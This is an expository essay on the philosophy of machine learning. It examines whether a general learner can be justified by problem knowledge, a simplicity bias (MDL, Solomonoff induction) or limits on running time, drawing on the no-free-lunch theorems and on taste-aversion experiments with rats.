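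## The view that the restriction comes from knowledge of the problem

The traditional answer is that the restriction comes from the person who uses the learner. A doctor who wants to predict a disease from blood tests already knows something about blood, and can choose a hypothesis class that reflects that knowledge. Vladimir Vapnik begins *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* by asking what one must know in advance about an unknown dependency to estimate it from observations. In his account, classical statistics required knowing almost everything about the dependency, with only a few parameters left to estimate. Vapnik answers that it's enough to know some general properties of the set of functions that the dependency belongs to.

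Sterkenburg finds a similar attitude in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's 2014 textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning*, which assumes some initial knowledge and doesn't address where it came from. He also finds it in the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 1991 described the fashionable picture of a learner as an agent that "already knows something and is trying to learn some more". Even Domingos, who complained that the theory doesn't help in choosing a class, later called induction a "knowledge lever" because it turns a little knowledge into a lot.

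### Data alone, or data and a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the most careful version of this view. They distinguish a data-only learner, a function whose only input is the training sample, from a model-dependent learner, which also takes a model as input. The model expresses what the user is prepared to assume.

ERM is model-dependent because it picks the hypothesis with the fewest errors from a set that someone must first specify. Bayesian learning is also model-dependent because it has no defined output without a prior, the initial weighting of hypotheses that it updates using the data.

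ERM becomes a data-only learner once the user fixes the class. ERM over intervals and ERM over small decision trees are two different data-only learners, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to each. It doesn't apply to ERM as such, because ERM has no class of its own. For the same reason, Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it makes no sense to ask what the world would have to be like for ERM as such to succeed.

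For a finite class F and n examples, ERM's expected error exceeds that of the best hypothesis in F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n), whatever the distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this a model-relative justification. If the user has reason to believe that the class contains a useful hypothesis, she also has reason to believe ERM will find one nearly as useful. The guarantee supports only this conditional, so her reason for believing in the class has to come from somewhere else.

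She only has to believe that some hypothesis in the class has an error well below 1/2, not that any of them is true. Bayesian learning can demand more. If the model is wrong but contains a distribution that would predict well, the Bayesian learner may never settle on that distribution, however much data it receives, and Grünwald has himself published cases of this. But a Bayesian whose prior expresses her beliefs gets a stronger justification, since according to those beliefs no other method has a lower expected error.

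The distinction fits some methods better than others. One can rewrite support vector machines, which look data-only, as a model-dependent method with a particular class already specified. It's less clear what the model would be for the nearest-neighbor rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore claim only that many standard methods are model-dependent.

### Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation

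This is enough to answer Wolpert's claim that cross-validation has no better a priori justification than its opposite. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a simple version of cross-validation, which splits n examples into two halves and runs m learning methods on the first half. Of the m rules this produces, it keeps the one with the fewest errors on the second half.

The m rules are fixed before the second half of the examples is used, so the last step is ERM over m hypotheses with n/2 fresh examples. The expected error of the chosen rule is at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best of the m methods. With 1,000 methods and 10,000 examples, the difference is at most 2.6 percentage points. With a million methods, far more than there are examples, it is at most 3.7 points.

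The same calculation in reverse shows that anti-cross-validation is, on average, within 2.6 points of the *worst* of the 1,000 methods. It can match cross-validation only if the best and worst methods differ by at most about 5.3 points, and then the choice between them hardly matters.

This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, which gives the two the same average error, because under his uniform weighting of targets the best and worst candidates both have errors close to 1/2, leaving cross-validation no useful difference to detect. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that his use of off-training-set error, another possible explanation, often makes no practical difference. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and a million examples, his measure and the usual one differ on average by less than one part in a million.

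The argument assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. It doesn't assume that the world is simple, or that the best method on the list is. The bound is the same for a thousand complicated procedures as for a thousand simple ones. A reviewer of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's paper objected that preferring what has worked so far is itself a bias, because it presumes that the evidence isn't misleading. They agree, but answer that the assumption of independent draws already includes this bias, and that the preference is provably right under that assumption. That seems a fair reply, though it means that the user has to know something about how the data arose as well as which methods to try.

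### Taste, sickness and shock in rats

In lecture slides on machine learning, Ben David (2024) uses animals to illustrate the need for such knowledge. Rats that survive a poisoned bait quickly learn to avoid its taste and smell, even though the sickness comes hours later. In a well-known 1948 experiment by B. F. Skinner, pigeons received food at intervals regardless of what they did, and came to repeat whatever they had happened to be doing when it arrived. Ben David asks how the rats are "smarter".

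*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) provides evidence for an answer. Rats drank flavored water from a spout, and every lick also set off a light and a noise, so they experienced the taste and the audiovisual cue together. Garcia and Koelling then gave some rats electric shocks and made others ill with X-rays or a lithium salt. When the experimenters later tested the two cues separately, the shocked rats avoided "bright, noisy water" but not sweet water, and the sick rats did the reverse (Garcia, 1981).

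Garcia, McGowan and colleagues (1968), in *Cues*, found the same pattern with food pellets. They paired one cue, the size or flavor of the pellet, with one punishment, illness from X-rays or pain from a shock, for each of four groups of rats. The rats ate less when flavor was followed by illness or size was followed by pain, but not with the other two combinations.

The crossover is important because it is evidence against two simpler explanations. If rats just noticed tastes more than sights and sounds, taste would also have been the better cue for shock. If illness were just a stronger punishment, it would have worked with both cues. Domjan (2015) makes this argument in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, but also points out that neither experiment had control groups. A sick rat might avoid any new taste for a while, and a shocked rat any light, without having learned a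 connection between the cue and the punishment. Domjan and his student Van Miller found both effects, but they disappeared within six hours.

In 1981 Miller and Domjan ruled this explanation out. Each rat had one session with a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by a shock, an injection of lithium to make it ill, or (for the controls) harmless saline. The next day, the shocked rats received lithium and the rats that had received lithium were shocked, so both groups had experienced both. Four days later each rat could choose between its original spout and plain water. Rats almost completely avoided the light if it had come before a shock and the taste if it had come before illness. They showed no sign of having learned to avoid a light that came before illness or a taste that came before a shock.

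This looks like a hypothesis class. Many sights, sounds and tastes come before any one bout of sickness, and if the rat had to consider them all, it couldn't learn from a single bout which one to avoid. If only tastes are candidates, one bout may be enough. In 1977 the psychologist Sam Revusky proposed, along roughly these lines, that the rat can connect a taste with illness hours later because the sights and sounds in between don't compete. The restriction doesn't seem to be enough for learning over long delays, though. Domjan reports that one-day-old pups already connect taste with illness and not with shock, but only if the lithium follows at once. A delay of 30 minutes was too long.

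The restriction also kept the rats that saw a light and then fell ill from connecting the two, although a learner with a different bias could have done so. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's terms, the rat behaves like a data-only learner with its model built in, since an experimenter can change what happens to it but can't give it another hypothesis class. Its method is good relative to the fact that what an animal eats is more likely to make it ill than what it sees while eating.

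### Local induction and Hume's problem

This example doesn't require nature to be uniform in general. David Hume thought that all reasoning from observed to unobserved cases assumes such uniformity, and that nobody can justify the assumption. We can't justify it by logic alone, because we can suppose without contradiction that a regularity will stop, or by past experience, because using past experience as evidence about the future already relies on the assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of the first half of this argument.

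They draw their reply from philosophers who defend a local view of induction. Elliott Sober argued in 1988 that Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one. The first claim is true, but the second doesn't follow from it, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that everyone has the same mother. For example, predicting illness from a taste depends on facts about food, while predicting an eclipse depends on facts about orbits.

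Samir Okasha and John Norton go further and deny that induction follows universal rules at all. This seems to fit machine learning badly, because a learning algorithm is such a rule. Okasha still accepts Bayesian updating, because its conclusions depend on prior opinions as well as data, but Norton rejects it too. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with Okasha that general rules are acceptable as long as the local assumption is one of their inputs. On this view, a bank can use cross-validation to detect fraud without any view about the structure of the universe.

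This answers Hume only in part. The local assumption needs its own justification, usually another induction with another assumption behind it, so Hume's circle becomes an endless regress, as Sober acknowledges. Okasha finds the regress less troubling because no single huge, untestable assumption has to support everything else. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that settles the matter, but they point out that the regress soon leads beyond machine learning to things people believe for other reasons, and from there it is the old problem of induction.

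Some philosophers also doubt that the local picture describes all of science. Marc Lange gives historical examples of inductions that scientists made with very little background theory to guide them. These cases matter here because a learner that begins with no knowledge of its problem would have even less to guide it.

### Where the model comes from

The main objection to this view is that the justification depends on already having a good list of methods, and the guarantee doesn't explain how anyone draws one up. If all thousand methods on the list are useless, so is the one that cross-validation picks. Wolpert calls it a paradox that people make inferences very well in practice, despite the no-free-lunch theorems and how little they know beforehand. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that their distinction doesn't resolve this.

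Sterkenburg replies that inquiry always starts from present beliefs. He draws on a pragmatist tradition going back to Charles Peirce, who held that merely writing down a question about a belief doesn't create real doubt about it. Isaac Levi later rejected what he called "pedigree epistemology", the demand that people justify the beliefs they already hold. On this view, model-relative guarantees are useful because they help people improve the beliefs they have, and there is no point in asking for a foundation beneath all beliefs.

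This is a convincing defense of the doctor with her blood tests, since nobody in any field can give a justification from nothing. It is less convincing for much of current machine learning. Sterkenburg admits that deep learning practitioners often choose a design by trial and error, without understanding its biases well, and trust the result because it does well on test data. He answers that they still have to narrow down the options somehow, and that some knowledge of the problem always guides them. That is probably true, but when nobody can state the assumption, it is hard to judge whether it suits the problem.

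The reply doesn't apply to the rats. A one-day-old pup has had almost no chance to acquire beliefs about food, and Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is the most plausible explanation of its selectivity. If so, the knowledge in its restriction came from the process that produced the pup, not from the pup itself.

A fully automatic general learner would, like the pup, have to learn whatever it encounters with no person choosing a model for each new problem, but it would lack the pup's ancestry. If the machine chooses the model from the data, the choosing procedure and the learner together form one function from data to hypotheses. This is a data-only learner, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it. Cross-validation over a large library of models doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody had to choose the models in it. A machine that takes its biases from earlier tasks still needs some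 bias to learn from those tasks.

Such a machine also cannot start from its present beliefs, because at the beginning it has only what its designers gave it. A human user who traces her assumptions back far enough reaches things she knows from outside machine learning, but a machine that is supposed to get all its knowledge by learning has no such outside knowledge. Sterkenburg and Grünwald can accept this, because they set out to justify methods that people use on particular problems. But whoever builds a single learner for all problems has to choose its initial bias before there is any particular problem to know about, so that choice needs a reason other than knowledge of the problem.

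## The view that a preference for short descriptions is enough

A designer who knows nothing about the problems a learner will face can still give it a preference for rules with short descriptions. This is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that, of two explanations that fit the facts equally well, the simpler is better. The preference can replace the choice of a hypothesis class, and some theorists argue that a general learner needs no other bias.

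### Weights instead of a hypothesis class

The proof for finite classes gave every hypothesis an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, but the shares can instead depend on description length. Suppose a language describes each hypothesis h in binary, and let |h| be the description's length in bits. Then h gets the weight 2^(−|h|), so each additional bit halves the weight. Every hypothesis the language can express gets some weight, and nobody has to set a maximum length in advance.

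The weights must not add up to more than 1, or the shares would add up to more than δ. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^(−n), so the strings of any one length would use up the whole amount. The total stays within 1 if no description is the beginning of another. For example, the descriptions 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly 1. Shalev-Shwartz's *Introduction to Machine Learning* points out that a language can always meet this requirement by ending every description with a special symbol.

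The Kraft inequality states that the weights in such a language never add up to more than 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove it by considering a process that tosses a fair coin repeatedly, writes down a 0 or a 1 each time, and stops as soon as the string is a complete description. The probability of stopping at a particular description of n bits is 2^(−n), because all n tosses must match it and no shorter description can end the process earlier. The process stops at one description at most, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

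### The description-length bound

If a single hypothesis is chosen before the learner draws its sample of m examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that its true error and sample error differ by at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

Now replace δ with the hypothesis's own share, δ · 2^(−|h|). The logarithm becomes |h| ln 2 + ln(2/δ). The shares add up to at most δ, so by the union bound the following holds for all hypotheses at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

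L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (|h| ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The square-root term is a safety margin that grows with the length of the rule. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.08 for a 200-bit rule and about 0.26 for a 2,000-bit rule. For a rule that makes no mistakes on the sample, the bound guarantees better accuracy than a coin toss only if the rule is shorter than about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes.

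The bound holds for any language fixed before the sample is seen, even a strange one, so the choice of language matters a great deal.

### Trading fit against length

A learner can use the bound by choosing the hypothesis with the smallest right-hand side. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the minimum description length (MDL) rule. Suppose that a 200-bit hypothesis gets 10% of the 10,000 examples wrong and a 2,000-bit hypothesis gets none wrong. The bound is 18.4% for the short hypothesis and 26.4% for the long one, so the learner chooses the short one. If the error rates stay the same as the number of examples grows, the learner switches to the long one at about 32,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, the bound is 12.7% for the short hypothesis and 8.3% for the long one.

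The true error of the chosen rule exceeds that of any other hypothesis by at most twice that hypothesis's margin. To come within five percentage points of the best 1,000-bit program with 99% confidence, the learner therefore needs about 559,000 examples. ERM needed the same number for the class of all programs of at most 1,000 bits, but someone had to choose that limit first. The MDL rule is a non-uniform learner, so it needs no such limit and can handle the class of all Python programs. Shalev-Shwartz calls MDL a "universal learner".

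Structural risk minimization, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, applies the same idea to a list of classes instead of single hypotheses. Each class gets a weight, and the learner minimizes the sample error plus a margin that depends on the class's capacity and weight. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example of fitting a polynomial to points on a graph, degree 2 fits the data badly, degree 10 fits the noise, and structural risk minimization over all degrees selects degree 3. A learner that doesn't know the right degree in advance needs only modestly more examples, because the number of extra examples grows with the logarithm of the class's position in the list.

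Statisticians also use the name MDL for a method based on data compression, which Jorma Rissanen published in 1978. It minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of the data when encoded using the rule. In the example with 10,000 labels, the 200-bit rule needs about 4,700 more bits to record which 1,000 labels it gets wrong, while the 2,000-bit rule needs none. The method therefore favors the long rule, whereas the bound favored the short one. Both methods penalize length, but a preference for short descriptions doesn't by itself determine how much fit to give up for a shorter rule.

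### Kolmogorov complexity

The most general version of this idea allows any computer program to serve as a description. Let U be a universal machine, which can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x. A string of a million 1s has a very low complexity, because a short program can print "1" a million times. A record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest program must store nearly the whole record. Switching to another universal machine changes K(x) by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines, though this constant can be large.

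Few strings are compressible. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A labeling of all possible inputs is also a string of bits, so almost all targets in the no-free-lunch average are incompressible. Lattimore and Hutter think learning these targets is no more interesting than predicting coin tosses.

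### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used these ideas to define an ideal predictor for sequences of 0s and 1s. Suppose the universal machine U receives an endless series of coin tosses as its program. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x. This is the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out programs with superfluous bits at the end. To predict what follows x, the predictor compares M(x0) with M(x1), the values for x followed by 0 and by 1. A classification problem becomes a sequence if each input is followed by its label, and the learner then has to predict the next label.

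The coin tosses produce all programs of the same length with equal probability, but they produce short programs more often than long ones. A 10-bit program that ignores the rest of its input runs whenever the first ten tosses match its bits, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. For a 20-bit program, the chance is about one in a million. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor, since the preference for simplicity follows from an assumption that looks neutral. The method also keeps every program that fits the data, as the Greek philosopher Epicurus recommended for explanations.

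M is also, up to a constant factor, a Bayesian mixture of all computable probability distributions and some further functions. Each distribution ν has prior weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes ν.

Solomonoff proved an error bound for this predictor in 1978. Let μ be the distribution that actually produces the sequence, and suppose that it is computable. Leaving aside a constant that depends on the machine U, the bound is

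Σ_t E[(ξ_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

μ_t is the true probability that bit t is a 1, given the bits before it, and ξ_t is the probability that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to the same event. The predictor rescales M so that the probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1. E is the average over infinite sequences drawn from μ, and the sum is over all bits of a sequence.

Hutter gives the derivation in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The mixture contains μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so it gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2. For a string of any length, this logarithm is the sum of the log ratios for its individual bits.

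The expected log ratio at a single bit is called the relative entropy, and it measures how far the prediction is from the true distribution. The relative entropies over the whole sequence thus add up to at most K(μ) ln 2. When an outcome has two possible values, the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities is at most half the relative entropy, which gives the bound.

If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the squared differences add up to at most about 347. In expectation, the predictor is therefore off by more than ten percentage points on at most about 34,700 bits, however long the sequence is. If μ always produces the same sequence, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* puts the number of mistakes on the order of K(μ). A predictor that guesses the more likely bit makes a mistake only if it gave the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less. Each mistake therefore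 adds at least ln 2 to its total log loss, which is at most about K(μ) ln 2, so it makes at most about 1,000 mistakes when K(μ) is 1,000 bits.

When the sequence is noisy, even somebody who knows μ will make mistakes. If that person would make E mistakes, Hutter shows that Solomonoff's predictor makes at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is about K(μ) ln 2. For a 1,000-bit μ and a million unavoidable mistakes, this is about 38,000 more, or 4%. (Both predictors here guess at random according to their probabilities.)

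Unlike PAC guarantees, these results do not require the data to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. The process may change over time or depend on its own past, as long as some program describes all of it. This is a substantial advantage, but the bound does not show when the mistakes will happen, because a process may behave simply for a billion steps and then change.

Past data can tighten the bound on future mistakes. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sequence that repeats one complicated image of a million bits. At the start, the bound allows hundreds of thousands of mistakes. Once the predictor has seen the image, a very short program can describe the rest by copying it, so the bound on future mistakes becomes very small.

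The preference for short programs also has an odd effect. After n 1s in a row, the predictor's probability for a 0 is roughly proportional to 2^(−K(n)). It therefore assigns a slightly higher probability to a 0 after a million 1s than after 982,093, because "a million" has a shorter description. The effect is tiny, and Rathmanner and Hutter defend it by arguing that simple numbers are more likely to be significant.

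### Lattimore and Hutter's free lunch

Solomonoff's predictor sees the right answer after every guess. In ordinary classification, the learner gets a training set and then has to label everything else without feedback. Lattimore and Hutter ask whether a preference for simplicity also helps in classification.

Suppose the inputs are all strings of n bits, and the learner knows the labels of all but k of them. If every target is equally likely, every method has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the remaining k. Lattimore and Hutter prove that if the target is instead drawn from Solomonoff's prior, some method has an expected error below 1/2 for large enough n.

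The method predicts 1 if every label in the training set is 1. Only 2^k targets fit such a training set, however large n is. One of them is the function that labels everything 1. As n grows, its prior probability stays above some fixed value, while the probabilities of the others shrink to zero. The method therefore gains on average from these training sets. For all other training sets, either always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 is wrong at most half the time, and the method uses whichever is better.

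This restores a free lunch, but Lattimore and Hutter call their result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny. They also point out that some unequal weightings have symmetries that leave all methods equal.

The second theorem is much more useful. It bounds the error of a method that picks the simplest labeling of all n inputs that agrees with the training labels. If the training set contains a small fraction θ of the inputs, and K(f) is the complexity of the target f given the list of inputs, then the method's error on the other inputs is at most about 2K(f)/(nθ).

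For the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, with 5% of them labelled and a target of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 4%. The theorem's constants, which Lattimore and Hutter put at 100 to 500 bits, could raise it to nearly 6%. For a random target, K(f) is about n and the bound gives no guarantee.

The training set has to be well spread across the possible inputs. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of the 16 strings of four bits, each labeled with its first bit. A learner that is given the first eight strings in numerical order sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is to label every string 0, which is wrong for all of the other eight. Choosing the training examples at random avoids this problem. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that even the best method would do well under Solomonoff's prior without a good training set.

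In this theorem, as in the PAC bound for a finite class, the error depends on the number of bits in the target divided by the number of labeled examples. The theorem therefore doesn't show that simplicity makes learning any faster than the earlier counting argument showed. It does add a single method that works for every compressible target, without anyone having to set a length limit first.

### How general the bias is

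Lattimore and Hutter accept that a preference for simplicity is a bias, but they call it universal because it doesn't favor any type of structured problem over another. Rathmanner and Hutter agree, and they dismiss the equal weighting behind the no-free-lunch theorems as absurd. In their view, a learner needs to assume that its environment has some structure, but not any particular kind.

Their case is strongest when they compare Solomonoff's predictor with its rivals. Over any amount of data, its total relative entropy exceeds that of any other computable predictor by at most the length of the other predictor's program, again up to a constant. If an expert with detailed knowledge of the problem writes a 10,000-bit program, its total advantage is at most 10,000 bits, plus the constant. This holds even if no program can compute the true distribution.

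Solomonoff's general predictor also avoids the kind of opponent that Putnam and Belot used against computable learners. A sequence that always contradicts its predictions exists, but no program can produce it, because the predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on any computable sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that we have no reason to expect an uncomputable process that would produce such a sequence, since every physical system we know of is computable.

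A fixed advantage of 10,000 bits in description length is negligible over a billion observations, but over ten it can determine which hypothesis a learner chooses. In the earlier example, a rat becomes ill after tasting something sweet and seeing a light. "Avoid that taste" and "avoid that light" are about equally short rules, so a preference for short descriptions gives a learner little reason to choose one over the other. A general learner would therefore need to become ill more times than the rat does, unless it already had other data about food.

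The free-lunch result also depends on where the targets come from. Lattimore and Hutter draw them from Solomonoff's prior and show that a method suited to that prior does better than chance. Drawing them from a different prior could often give a similar result for a different method. The theorem shows that simplicity is a useful bias if simple problems are common, but it can't show how common simple problems are.

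Rathmanner and Hutter answer that the world is clearly full of structure, and that any animal or machine has to exploit structure in order to learn. The first claim is itself an induction from past observations, so it is open to Hume's charge of circularity. The second supports the argument that a learner loses nothing by assuming some structure exists, since every method fails if there is none. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that program length is the right way to measure structure.

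Another argument is that anyone who gives every program some weight must eventually favor short ones. At most 1,000 programs can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, so in an infinite list the weights have to shrink as the programs get longer. The argument is correct but very weak. Someone could still prefer million-bit programs to 100-bit ones, as long as the preference reverses at some greater length, and every practical problem might involve only programs shorter than that.

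Solomonoff's approach brings back, in a mild form, the single large assumption that the local view of induction avoided. It assumes only that the world is computable, which is enough to guarantee that the predictor eventually succeeds.

### When the shortest program is long

The error bound is finite for any computable process, but it can be too large to be useful. If the shortest program for μ has a trillion bits, the predictor may make about a trillion mistakes before it has learned the process, so the bound is useless for a learner that will see only a billion bits. The description-length bound has the same limitation, since with 10,000 examples it gives no guarantee for rules longer than 900 bytes. Defenders of this view must therefore assume, in addition to computability, that the processes people care about have programs that are short compared with the available data.

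No learner can determine in advance that the true process is as short as a program that fits the data so far, because the process may have complications that haven't shown up yet.

Rathmanner and Hutter can reply that the relevant length shrinks as the learner gains experience. After n observations, it is the length of a program that describes the process given those observations, as in the example of the repeated image. In their account, a learner's beliefs after one problem serve as its prior for the next. A doctor's knowledge of blood would then be the result of earlier data, and a general predictor that had received the same data would start from a similar position.

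This is a good reply, and it turns the previous section's view into a special case, in which a simplicity bias produces knowledge of the problem from enough experience. But it requires the earlier data to be available and relevant. A person's biases may depend on the experience of millions of generations of ancestors, and nobody can give a machine a record of that. The reply also doesn't reduce the total amount of data needed, since the learner still needs enough data at some point to account for the complexity of the world.

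### A standard that no program can meet

Solomonoff's predictor can't be built, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, another program could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is more than a billion bits. That second program would need only the routine for computing K, the number one billion and a few instructions, so it might be thousands of bits long. But it would print a string that no program of a billion bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. M can't be computed either, although a program can approach it from below by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer.

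Solomonoff answered in 1997 that the predictor can still serve as a "gold standard". Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess. Searching every possible game to its end would give perfect play but is far too slow, and the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with a limited search. Chemists similarly use approximations to quantum electrodynamics, because exact calculations are infeasible for almost any real molecule. Rathmanner and Hutter regard MDL with a restricted set of codes as a similar approximation to Solomonoff's predictor.

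The comparison with chess only partly works. A chess program can search a simplified endgame completely and check its approximation against the perfect answer. But someone who has found a 5,000-bit program that produces some data generally can't tell whether a 500-bit program would also produce it. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that useful approximations may be easier to find for problems that are merely infeasible than for uncomputable ones.

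Small departures from the ideal can also add more error than they seem to. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives an example with two possible sequences, all 1s with probability 3/4 and all 0s with probability 1/4. The ideal mixture gives the first bit a 3/4 chance of being a 1. Suppose an approximation lowers this by one percentage point. The relative entropy between the two predictions is only about 0.0003, but the average error rises by nearly 0.004 when measured by squared Hellinger distance, a common measure that compares the square roots of probabilities. The ratio of added error to relative entropy is even larger for smaller departures. The ideal mixture isn't the best predictor by this measure, since giving the first bit a 9/10 chance of being a 1 would make the average error lower.

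More fundamentally, the result of Legg and colleagues implies that every approximation fails to learn some computable patterns. Two approximations may miss different patterns, and a preference for short descriptions doesn't determine which patterns it is better to miss. That choice is also an inductive bias, and it can't be derived from the gold standard, which misses none of them.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David remark that their book should seemingly have ended with its chapter on description length, since predictors people can write in C++ probably include everything we can hope to learn in practice. They continue the book because searching through all C++ programs would take far too long.

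## The view that running time must be limited as well

Sample bounds depend on the number of hypotheses, not on computing time, so they don't explain why searching all C++ programs takes too long. A rule may take too long to label an input, or a learner may take too long to find the rule. Limiting the running time of each hypothesis addresses the first problem but helps much less with the second.

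Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for either problem. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone isn't an adequate foundation for efficient learning. They call for a theory of time-limited descriptions and a theory of how hard such descriptions are to find or recognize.

### A time limit on each hypothesis

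We can let every program of at most L bits in a fixed language run for at most T steps per input. The label is the program's output if it finishes in that time, and 0 otherwise. Every program then defines a rule that labels every input, even if it would otherwise run forever.

ERM over this class is computable, because the learner can run each program for T steps on each training example and keep the program that makes the fewest mistakes. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs, so with m examples this takes at most about 2^(L+1) · m · T steps. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar budget and rejects any program that fails to compile or answer in time.

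A time limit ensures that the learner always finishes, but it does not reduce the number of examples the sample bound requires. For programs of at most 1,000 bits, the earlier figure of about 14,000 examples holds whether T is a thousand steps or 10^100. A strict limit can also exclude the only accurate rule, which raises the approximation error.

Time limits also avoid Soloveichik's result that no program can learn all computable functions non-uniformly and determine when it has seen enough. Suppose the target runs in polynomial time, but the learner doesn't know which polynomial. The learner can list every program with every time limit of the form n^c + c, where n is the length of the input and c is a whole number. Every entry on this list answers every input, so the learner can test the entries in order without getting stuck on one that never halts. If the target is at position i, the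 learner needs at most m(i) examples. Soloveichik's hard target isn't on the list, because computing it requires trying every labeling of a group of points, which takes more than polynomial time.

### Programs with stored tables

A time limit without a length limit can fail to exclude any functions. Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits, and a program contains a 128-kilobyte table with one bit for each of the 1,048,576 strings. To label an input, the program uses it as an address in the table and reads the bit stored there. This takes a few dozen steps on a machine that can jump to any place in its memory. Every function of 20 bits has a program of this kind, so the class of programs that answer within 1,000 steps includes all of them. This is the class for which the learner had to see nine in ten inputs to get its error down to 5%.

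The same thing happens with 30 bits or 300. The tables get much longer, but a lookup still takes only about as many steps as reading the input.

Restricting the class to polynomial-time rules doesn't help either. For any finite set of strings and any labeling of them, some polynomial-time program stores that labeling in a table and outputs 0 for every other string. The class therefore shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension is infinite and no learner can PAC learn it, even with unlimited computing time. The class is non-uniformly learnable only because bigger tables make programs longer and move them further down the list.

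A circuit, by contrast, is a fixed network of logic gates, each of which combines two earlier signals into one. Evaluating the circuit takes one operation per gate. It has no memory apart from its gates and wiring, so it can store a table only by adding gates.

A description of a gate needs only its type and the two signals it combines. In a circuit with 20 inputs and 1,000 gates, the type takes 4 bits, since there are 16 possibilities, and each signal takes 10. The whole circuit therefore takes 24,000 bits, and the PAC bound for the realizable case is about 333,000 examples. In general, describing a circuit with s gates takes on the order of s log s bits. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) uses this fact to turn results about programs into results about circuits. A limit on circuit size therefore limits both running time and description length.

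The same count shows that circuits with 30,000 gates can compute only a tiny fraction of the 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits, because each circuit can be described in about 1.01 million bits.

A program can be much shorter than a circuit for the same rule, because a loop of a few bytes can repeat an instruction a million times, while a circuit needs separate gates for every repetition. A short program can therefore run for a long time, so programs need a limit on running time as well as one on length.

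### Charging for time

A learner can also charge for running time instead of setting a maximum, just as the description-length bound charges for length. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, Kt, does both. For a string x, it is

Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of [ |p| + log₂ t(p) ],

where |p| is the length of p in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Each additional bit costs as much as doubling the running time. For example, a 1,000-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps (about a trillion) and a 1,030-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps (about a thousand) both cost 1,040. A billionfold increase in speed is therefore worth only 30 bits.

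Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. For any string x, some program stores x and prints it. Let C be this program's length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Any program with a smaller sum has fewer than C bits and takes fewer than 2^C steps, so we can find Kt(x) by running finitely many programs for a limited time.

Levin's search, which Goldreich and Ron adapted for their universal learning algorithm, tries programs roughly in order of their length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of their running time. In each phase k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it runs every program p of at most k bits for 2^(k−|p|) steps and checks the result. In a learning problem, it checks whether the program labels the training sample correctly.

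If no program is the beginning of another, the Kraft inequality implies that phase k takes at most 2^k steps, so all phases up to k take fewer than 2^(k+1) steps in total. A program of ℓ bits that labels the sample correctly in t steps finishes by phase ℓ + log₂ t, rounded up. The search therefore takes fewer than 4 · 2^ℓ · t steps, not counting the time spent on checking.

The search is therefore slower than the successful program by a factor that depends only on that program's length, but this factor is enormous. For a 50-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, the bound is about 4.5 × 10^18 steps, or 143 years at a billion steps per second. Ten more bits raise this to about 146,000 years.

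A prior can also take running time into account. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A short program may need 2^1000 steps to print its output, and Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalize it for the long running time. A speed prior gives low probability to strings that no program can compute quickly. One simple version gives a program p the weight 2^(−|p|) / t(p), which equals 2^(−c), where c is the program's Levin cost.

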